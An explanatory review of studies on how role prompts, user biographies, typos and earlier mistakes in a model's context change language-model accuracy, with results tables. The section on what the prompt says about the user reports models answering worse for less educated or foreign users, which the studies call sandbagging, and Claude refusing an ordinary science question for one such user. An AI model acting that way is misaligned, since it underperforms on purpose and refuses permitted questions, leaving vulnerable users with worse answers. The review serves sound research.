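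*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested roles on nine open models, using 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in all. An expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Accuracy also rose with the education level in the role, but only by about 0.7 points per level, or about 3.5 points across the six levels from "uneducated" to graduate.

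Details with no bearing on skill could lower accuracy even more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told the models things like "Your name is Victor" or "Your favorite color is green", and in the worst cases accuracy dropped by almost 30 points. This exaggerates the problem, because they reported the worst of twelve names and the worst of six colours for each task, and one of twelve names will often do badly by chance. But irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average. Since a favourite colour is unrelated to competence, a drop after a role prompt isn't enough to show that the model has lowered its estimate of the author's skill.

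The main evidence for large benefits comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested 20 models on seven sets of questions and reported improvements of up to 44 percentage points from expert roles. Gemma 3 12B appears to have gained the most, on five-option algebra questions. It scored 20.87% with a plain prompt, 23.23% when told to think step by step, and 67.32% with an expert role.

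Gemma's algebra score of 20.87% is about what guessing would give, but it solved 86.2% of the school mathematics problems with a plain prompt, so it was almost certainly better at algebra than that score suggests. Khan and colleagues' program took the first text that fitted the expected form as the answer, so the role may mainly have led Gemma to present its answer in a way the program could read. GPT-4.1's algebra results also varied strangely: 80.31% with a plain prompt, 82.68% with a role from the researchers' list, and 68.50% with a role it had generated itself. Marking a sample of the answers by hand would show how much of the benefit is real.

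*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also describes earlier findings on roles as mixed. The evidence suggests that calling a recent model an expert has little or no benefit on factual questions.

### What the prompt says about the user

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic put a short biography of a very educated or very uneducated user before questions from TruthfulQA. The models answered less accurately for the uneducated user, which the researchers called sandbagging. They suggested that people who rate answers during training may reward those that match their own beliefs, so a model could learn to repeat popular misconceptions to users who seem likely to hold them.

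*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) points out that Perez and colleagues didn't report how accurate the models were without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues added this control and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on the 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users than with no biography.

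In this main experiment, the less educated users also wrote differently. One was a Texan called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'", and another was a Russian villager with imperfect English. So Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a second experiment with pairs of biographies that had identical hobbies and very similar wording, and differed only in education.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
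|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

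The three models behaved very differently. GPT-4 showed no significant effect, so its drop in the first experiment may have come from the way the users wrote or from other details in their biographies. Llama 3's score on the science questions fell 21 points for educated American users, more than it did for less educated Americans. Every biography improved its TruthfulQA score. Llama 3 seems to have reacted more to the presence of a biography than to the user's education.

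Claude is the only model that clearly did worse for less educated users in both countries. But on SciQ, its score dropped 26 points for the less educated Iranian user and only 4 for the less educated American. If Claude were only matching the user's level of education, nationality shouldn't have mattered this much, so social bias is a better explanation for the difference.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted against it. Claude refused 3.6% of questions when given no biography and 10.9% when the biography described a less educated foreign user. It wouldn't tell the Russian villager which bombs release much of their energy as heat, though not for lack of knowledge, since it correctly answered "nuclear bombs" when given no biography.

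Other replies look like role-play. When a question about the evolution of eggs followed the biography of Jimmy, the Texan user, Claude replied, "This ol' boy's expertise lies more in automotive repair and wood whittlin'". Those were Jimmy's hobbies, so Claude had taken his biography as a description of itself. The researchers had placed the biography directly before the question, which may have made this confusion more likely. In such cases, the model treats information about the user as information about the author of the answer, as a base model easily could.

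The multiple-choice format rules out the most charitable explanation, that the model was simplifying its answers for the reader. Simpler wording may help someone with little schooling, but choosing the wrong option doesn't help them. In a study of open-ended answers, it would be much harder to tell simplification from lower quality.

Vaugrante and colleagues also repeated the education test and found no effect. Across their six models, accuracy was about 1 percentage point lower with either kind of biography than with none, and 0.1 points higher for the poorly educated user than for the highly educated one. But their questions tested reasoning, not popular misconceptions as TruthfulQA does. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users only on the TruthfulQA questions designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. The user's education may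 therefore matter mainly when a question has a wrong answer that many people believe.

Real users rarely describe their background, so an assistant would usually have to infer their knowledge from their questions. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) found that this can easily go wrong. In a study of people using an assistant while taking a test, novices often copied the exam questions almost word for word. Their messages were longer, contained more jargon and seemed more expert than those of the experts. A model that matched its answers to this apparent expertise would have given the novices answers that were too brief and technical.

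### Typos, tone and informal writing

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style of a patient's message changes the medical advice a model gives. The researchers took about 200 messages from cancer patients and Reddit users and made nine versions of each, meant to preserve the medical facts. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version three times.

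The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get a test or other resource. Advice from these models varies even when the message stays the same, so they subtracted the variation between repeated answers to the original. The table shows what remained, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home, wrongly |
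|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, which may have been partly reasonable because a doctor might also interpret the same symptoms differently if the patient tended to exaggerate. A Llama model rewrote these messages, making them 10–15% longer, and also classified the advice, so its errors may have affected the results too.

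The effects of the smaller changes don't fit quality inference very well. Typos are a clearer sign of carelessness than the patient's gender, yet swapping the gender did at least as much harm. Gourabathina and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second experiment, with 1,333 medical cases and simulated consultations. When the models read the written case, typos lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 7.0 points and swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.7. The models therefore seem to have been sensitive to almost any change, whether or not it made the writer seem careless.

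The effect on answers to the patients' messages was also narrower than a general decline in quality. The models wrongly told more patients to stay at home, but their overall accuracy didn't change. Those errors are still a serious problem, because missing an illness is usually worse than an unnecessary appointment.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested newer models and compared typos with fillers such as "um" and "you know", another sign of informal writing. They took 1,000 questions from each of four sets covering reading, common sense and mathematics. In one condition they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 10% of the words, and in another they swapped adjacent letters.

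| Model | Clean text | Wrong key in 10% of words | Swapped letters in 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on high | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Fillers such as "um" had almost no effect. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with clean text, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters. Fillers make a message informal but leave it easy to read, so the comparison suggests that the drop with swapped letters comes more from misreading than from an inference about the writer. The control is imperfect because people associate carelessness with typos more than with fillers.

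Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to how misspelt words are split into tokens. A misspelt word usually breaks into unusual fragments, which then receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention. When the researchers replaced both the fragments' representations and the model's attention pattern with those from the clean text, three of the four open models recovered 45–71% of their lost accuracy on school mathematics. This shows that the fragments matter, but it can't rule out quality inference, because restoring the clean words also removes the evidence of a careless writer.

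The failures in mathematics mostly involved numbers. A slip that turns 48 into 84 changes the question, and even a perfect reader couldn't know what the user meant. This may also be why spell-checking the prompt, or asking the model to repair it first, didn't reliably restore accuracy. More surprisingly, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning turned on, so writing out intermediate steps evidently doesn't protect a model from misreading the question.

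An experiment with Japanese text is a better control than one with fillers. People usually type Japanese by its sound, and software converts the sounds into characters, so a careless writer often picks the wrong word with the right pronunciation. Readers notice these errors but can usually tell what the writer meant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) found that these errors lowered models' average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, from 60.9%. Replacing characters with unintended ones lowered it substantially more. Obvious carelessness therefore had almost no effect on accuracy when the text was still easy to interpret.

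In some tests, non-native English lowers accuracy more than typos do. According to *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of MMLU questions correctly in standard English and 80.8% at the highest rate of typos. When the questions had no typos but were reworded in the English of speakers of seven other languages, it scored between 68.8% and 73.7%. DeepSeek-3.2 showed a similar drop. A loss of 12 to 17 points is surprisingly large for such a capable model, and some questions may have lost part of their meaning when reworded. Asking people to answer the reworded questions would be a simple way to check.

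The best evidence that chat models match the quality of a user's writing comes from *Lost in Translation* by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026). They took real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each into several English versions of varying fluency. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models.

The models rarely repeated spelling or grammatical mistakes from the request. But when the request's content, organisation or vocabulary was weaker, their replies tended to be weaker in the same respect. Improving one aspect of the request by one point on a four-point scale raised the overall quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Improving an aspect from the worst level to the best would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points.

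The effect is small, but as quality inference predicts, the models produced generally weaker work without copying particular mistakes. The result also avoids the problem with most typo studies, because the models evidently understood the requests well enough to write fluent replies.

There are other explanations, however. A model that answers simple writing in simple words may be adapting sensibly to its reader. A poorly developed request may also contain less information, although human raters scored a sample of the translations 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning. When a user asks for help editing a text, a good reply often keeps much of the original wording. Another language model rated the replies, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

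### Controls for each explanation

An experiment can change one cue while keeping the question, the medical facts or the exam options the same. The most useful controls depend on which explanation the researchers want to separate from quality inference:

| Other explanation | Useful control | Result that would favour quality inference |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys a role | Ask for the role's tone of voice but the best possible answer | Accuracy stays low |
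| The model simplifies for its reader | Say that the answer is for an expert colleague of the user | The answer is still weak |
| The model reflects social bias | Vary nationality and gender while keeping education and wording the same | Only signs of skill matter |
| The model misreads the text | Have it restate the question, and keep only cases where it does so correctly | It still answers worse than with clean text |

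The last control needs care, because a correct restatement puts a clean version of the question into the context. A separate copy of the model could restate the question, so that the copy that answers still gets only the careless version.

None of these controls directly measures how much sensitivity remains after a model is trained as an assistant. To measure this, researchers could give the same careful and careless prompts to a base model and to the chat model made from it. The careless prompts should contain obvious signs of carelessness but still be easy to read, as with the Japanese errors. If the careless prompts made the base model's answers much worse but not the chat model's, the assistant training would be the likely reason.

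## Models that read their own earlier mistakes

Everything a model writes joins its context, so in a long task it increasingly continues its own text, including its mistakes. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports that 128 of 600 answers to factual questions stated a wrong fact and then added at least one claim that built on it.

Those later claims depended on the first one. The more worrying possibility is that a mistake also makes a model worse at steps that don't depend on it. This is harder to show than it sounds, because long tasks often fail even if no mistake ever causes another. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it has an even chance of completing

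H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps without an error. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A low success rate on long tasks is therefore no evidence that models respond to their own errors. For that, accuracy on single steps has to fall as mistakes accumulate, and the growing length of the text must not be the cause.

### A running total over 100 turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple task. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57.

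The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. When the researchers tested looking up numbers and adding them as separate tasks, models were nearly perfect at both. In the main test, they used seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

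To see whether the model got worse at individual steps, the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the conversation went on.

Either the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused the fall in accuracy. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format and chose what fraction would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories had the same number of turns, so accuracy with the error-free history shows the effect of length alone.

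Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The paper plots these accuracies but does not list the values.

Larger models handled long histories better, but they did not handle errors better. Given an error-free history, three models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the researchers added errors to the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, and that the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors. As with Codex, a model that starts near 100% can lose more points, so the size of the drop doesn't reliably show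 which model is most sensitive to errors. These are still the clearest results in the paper, because neither length nor lack of ability can explain why a nearly perfect model gets worse.

### Why reasoning helped

When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training that rewards correct answers may have made these models less likely to imitate the earlier text. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led the models to handle each turn separately.

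The earlier totals didn't appear in the models' reasoning. A model that ignores those totals has to add all the numbers again from the beginning, so these models may have avoided the errors without being more resistant to them. Models that answered immediately couldn't redo the addition this way. Without writing out steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one reply, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100.

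Gemma 3 models still got worse as errors accumulated, even when they wrote out steps. For these models, the researchers left the steps from earlier turns in the conversation, because the models stopped writing out steps when the earlier ones were removed.

The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept a written counter accurate when each turn only added one, on tasks where Sinha and colleagues' running total would have gone wrong. A long history alone doesn't stop a model from keeping track of a number.

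Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. From other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents, they judged that something similar had occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are rough because there were no matching runs with the mistakes removed to compare against. Many of the notes describe agents repeating the same failed action, which sounds more like copying than a general drop in quality.

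### A failed draft in the prompt

Other work shows that reasoning doesn't always protect a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions were real attempts by strong open models, and the researchers used only problems that these models solved some of the time.

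One of the eight tests was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The table compares it with problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest:

| Model | HMMT 2025, no draft | One wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
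| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 79.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

The open models' losses on the Game of 24 are well supported because they were measured on 653 puzzles. The evidence for the strongest models is much weaker. The contest tests had only 10 to 21 problems each, and GPT-5 lost about six points on two of them and almost nothing on the other two.

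Correct drafts generally raised scores, so the extra length of the prompt can't explain these losses. A few weak models did slightly better with wrong drafts. On the 2024 HMMT problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 5.1% with no draft, 7.4% with one wrong draft and 9.8% with two. The drafts came from much stronger models, so they probably contained some useful steps.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to measure how closely a model followed the draft. A solution can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and an operation wherever two branches join. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the fewest insertions, deletions or changes of a number or operation needed to turn one tree into the other. For example, the draft (8 − 4) × (7 + 1) makes 32. The correct solution (8 − 4) × (7 − 1) is at a distance of one because only the plus sign has to change.

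For each draft, the researchers compared solutions a model wrote after seeing it with solutions the same model wrote without it, since a model might make similar attempts anyway. The solutions written after seeing the draft were noticeably closer to it. The prompt had allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but removing that permission barely changed the result. The models had evidently copied the structure of the failed attempt, even when no line was the same.

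### Knowing that the draft is wrong

Telling a model that a draft is wrong does not always bring its score back to normal. Cheng and colleagues labelled the draft "INCORRECT" several times in the prompt and told the model not to copy the draft's final answer. On the 2025 HMMT problems, Nemotron-32B then scored 77.1%, close to its 80.4% without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B scored only 27.1%, less than half its normal score. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning than without it on all four contests. On one of them, it scored 43.8% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 25.0% with a labelled one.

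On MMLU, by contrast, most of the models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Qwen3-32B rose from 70.6% to 80.5%. But MMLU is multiple choice, and telling a model that one of four options is wrong raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. On GPQA, which is also multiple choice, the six models tested this way scored lower than with no draft, despite the same hint.

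The researchers also separately analysed the answers in which the model had judged the draft to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B got 33.9% of these right on the 2025 HMMT problems, compared with 57.2% without a draft. Nemotron-32B got 85.7%, up from 80.4%. This selection favours answers in which the model was already reasoning well, so GPT-OSS-20B's loss is more convincing and Nemotron's gain is less so.

A model can recognise that a draft is wrong without finding all its errors. The prompt told models to stop checking at the first fatal error, so a model could fix that one step and keep a bad approach. The draft also stays in the context, where the model can still copy from it. If the model infers from the context how good its next text should be, recognising the error would not remove that inference, because a verdict of "incorrect" confirms that the text so far contains poor work.

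This is a problem for systems that ask a model to improve its own answer over several rounds. When GPT-OSS-20B revised its answers this way, its accuracy gradually fell. When it instead solved each problem several times from scratch and a program took the most common answer, accuracy rose.

### One wrong answer, repeated

Nam and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of copying. They gave seven small open models questions from GPQA's hardest set, each after a conversation in which the assistant had answered the same question wrongly. Each question has four options, and they chose the wrong answer at random. They then checked how many of a model's wrong choices matched the one in the conversation.

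After two earlier mistakes, 45% to 87% of wrong choices were repeats, depending on the model. The range rose to 65% to 94% after five mistakes and 75% to 99% after ten. A model that ignored the conversation and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options would repeat the given error 33% of the time. On that assumption, copying accounts for 18% of wrong choices in the least affected model after two mistakes, and at least 63% in every model after ten.

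Some scores were also too low for a general loss of quality to explain. After three earlier mistakes, Gemma 2 2B answered only 3.5% of the questions correctly, while random guessing would get about 25% right. To score that far below chance, a model has to favor one particular wrong answer.

The models' answers also became less varied. Nam and colleagues asked each question 50 times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 2 when a model chooses all four options equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. The entropy for Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.86 to 0 after ten mistakes. A merely incompetent author should make a variety of mistakes, so this also suggests that the models were copying rather than imitating such an author.

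However, the experiment's design favoured copying to some extent. Every turn repeated the same question, so the models had an obvious answer to copy and no chance to make unrelated mistakes. To test whether models infer quality from the earlier text, one would put wrong answers to other questions in the conversation and then ask a new question.

### Copied errors and new ones

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separated the effect of having a mistake in the text from the effect of labeling it as a mistake. The study used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office where an agent writes short commands to find files or create calendar events. Gumaan gave each model a history containing a failed command and its error message, then calculated how likely the model was to write the same command next. Among four possible commands, the average probability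 of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral one that didn't say whether the command had worked. Most of the increase in the failed command's probability remained. Across these tests and a second set on repairing programs, the presence of the failed text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. If the models had been inferring that the agent was incompetent, being told that it had failed should have mattered much more. The correct command shared most of its words with the failed one, so its probability also rose, but by much less.

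The running-total experiment is the best evidence for a broader effect. The word usually changed between turns, and the total nearly always did, so repeating an earlier wrong answer wouldn't explain most of the new errors. Sinha and colleagues describe the change as drift "toward a personality that makes errors", which is another way of describing quality inference.

There are reasons to doubt this, though. The models may have learned a different rule from the history. If half of the earlier totals don't match the list of numbers, the text no longer looks much like an exercise in addition, whoever wrote it. A model may also sometimes have just copied the previous total. The researchers didn't sort the errors by type, which would help.

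A third doubt comes from the mixture formula. If careless authors spread their errors over many different answers, as in the chess example, a program that always picks the most probable answer should show no decline. Yet Sinha and colleagues saw the same decline over a conversation when they used the models this way. They report this check only for the models' own histories, not for the invented ones. Even so, the result suggests something was interfering with the calculation itself. Quality inference could still be responsible if a network that predicts careless work also devotes less of its computation to getting the sum right, but no one has shown that this happens.

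Copying explains most of the evidence from repeated questions and failed commands, and part of the evidence from failed drafts. The running total is the only case here that copying doesn't explain well. A useful next experiment would put mistakes from one task, such as spelling, before a different task, such as addition. The model would have no relevant error or false rule to copy, so a drop in accuracy would be evidence for quality inference. If quality inference is the cause, telling the model that someone else made the mistakes should reduce the drop.

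### Removing mistakes from the context

If mistakes in the context cause more mistakes, removing them should help. In the running-total task, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns, and a shorter history worked better. But this task is unusually well suited to dropping earlier turns, because the model needs only the latest total. A programming agent that couldn't see its earlier turns might also lose the user's request.

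Telling the model to check its earlier total on every turn worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of room. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Cheng and colleagues tried to clean up wrong drafts instead of discarding them. In one method, the model revised the draft before using it. In the other, it first worked out a general strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the steps that seemed correct and useful. The table gives the results on GPQA. The second column is for a prompt that didn't ask the model to check the draft, which is the fairest comparison:

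| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 38.2% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 39.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |

Filtering recovered most or all of the loss, much more than revising did, probably because a model revising a draft still works from it, whereas a model that filters starts again from the problem. Results on the other tests were more mixed. Both methods at least double the computation, and starting over without the draft would have done about as well on these problems. Filtering makes more sense when nobody knows whether the draft is right, since a correct draft is worth keeping.

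A fresh start can also lead an agent to repeat its mistake. When Gumaan's agents made a mistake, one version of the software deleted the failed command and its error message and let the agent try again. Agents then repeated the exact command 2.6 times as often as with the ordinary history, and completed no more tasks. Deleting the mistake prevents the model from copying it but restores the context that produced it, and a model that always picks its most probable command will then pick the same one again. In the probability tests, by contrast, Gumaan had made the failed commands by altering correct ones, so the models had no tendency to choose them beforehand.

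Replacing the failed command with a short description of the problem, such as that an argument had the wrong format, worked better. This removed 76% of the increase in the command's probability and almost eliminated exact repeats. Telling the model not to repeat failed commands didn't help. Within each model family, larger models copied less, so the effect may be weaker in the much larger models that people now use as agents.

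### When the mistake has already had consequences

Deleting the record of a mistake also doesn't undo the mistake. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers stopped 319 runs after the agent entered a wrong value. They left the grid as it was, changed the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured how many of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, had the right value at the end.

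| History given to the model | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake visible | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note identifying the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The rewritten history looked cleaner than the original but led to worse results. About a third of the loss came from the square with the wrong value. The simplest explanation for that part is that the model treated the square as finished and left the value in place. The rest of the loss came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for it.

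Neither copying nor quality inference predicts this result. The rewritten history contained the correct value, so a model that copied it should have done better. The rewrite also made the earlier agent look more competent, which should have improved the work on other squares if the model was matching the agent's quality. The result is only weak evidence against quality inference, because the researchers changed one mistake in several hundred messages, and the change also gave the model false information about the grid.

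The truthful note helped mainly because it revealed an answer. About 12 points of its 15-point advantage over the empty note came from the square it named. The source may also have made some difference, because the note came from the user, while the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own action.

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with a shared database. They stopped the agent just after it changed the database, then varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the history reported success or failure.

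| State of the database | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% of tasks completed | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

In both rows, agents did better with the true report. A false report of failure often led them to repeat a change that had already been made. In tasks where the change had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added a duplicate in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, but in only 4% after a true report of success. The failure report included the statement that no data had changed, and this wording may explain some of the duplicates.

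Such mismatches are common even when nobody edits the history. In the original grid runs, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid still contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as entered. A history that identifies errors is therefore safer than one that only looks clean, at least while the effects of those errors remain.

### Training models to recover

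Developers can also train models to cope with mistakes in their context. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with a correct draft and half with a wrong one. After a wrong draft, the example solution identified the error and then solved the problem from the beginning without referring to the draft. With wrong drafts, the model's score rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one mathematics contest, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three. On all four, it still scored lower with a wrong draft than with no draft. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts, which is a drawback if most drafts are correct.

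Nam and colleagues rewarded models for answering correctly after conversations that contained invented mistakes. This raised accuracy by an average of 43% relative to ordinary reward training when the mistakes came from the assistant, and by 60% when they came from the user. With three earlier mistakes by the assistant, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 47.3% to 65.2% on tests of social reasoning but didn't improve on tests of logical reasoning.

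Such training might also just teach a model to avoid any answer already in the conversation. On a four-option question, guessing among the other three would be right 33% of the time. Gemma 2 2B scored 33.8% on the hard GPQA questions after this training, compared with 4.0% after ordinary training, so at least in that case the improvement need not reflect better reasoning.

The training didn't reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. To ignore someone else's wrong answer, a model only needs abilities it already has. When the wrong answer is its own, it also has to find a better method, and reading its failed attempts makes that harder.

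In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into worked solutions and trained models to notice and correct them. This brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks, and models that caught an error often repeated it. The researchers found that the trained models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the artificial ones, because the two kinds differed. They think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts, has worked better for teaching self-correction.
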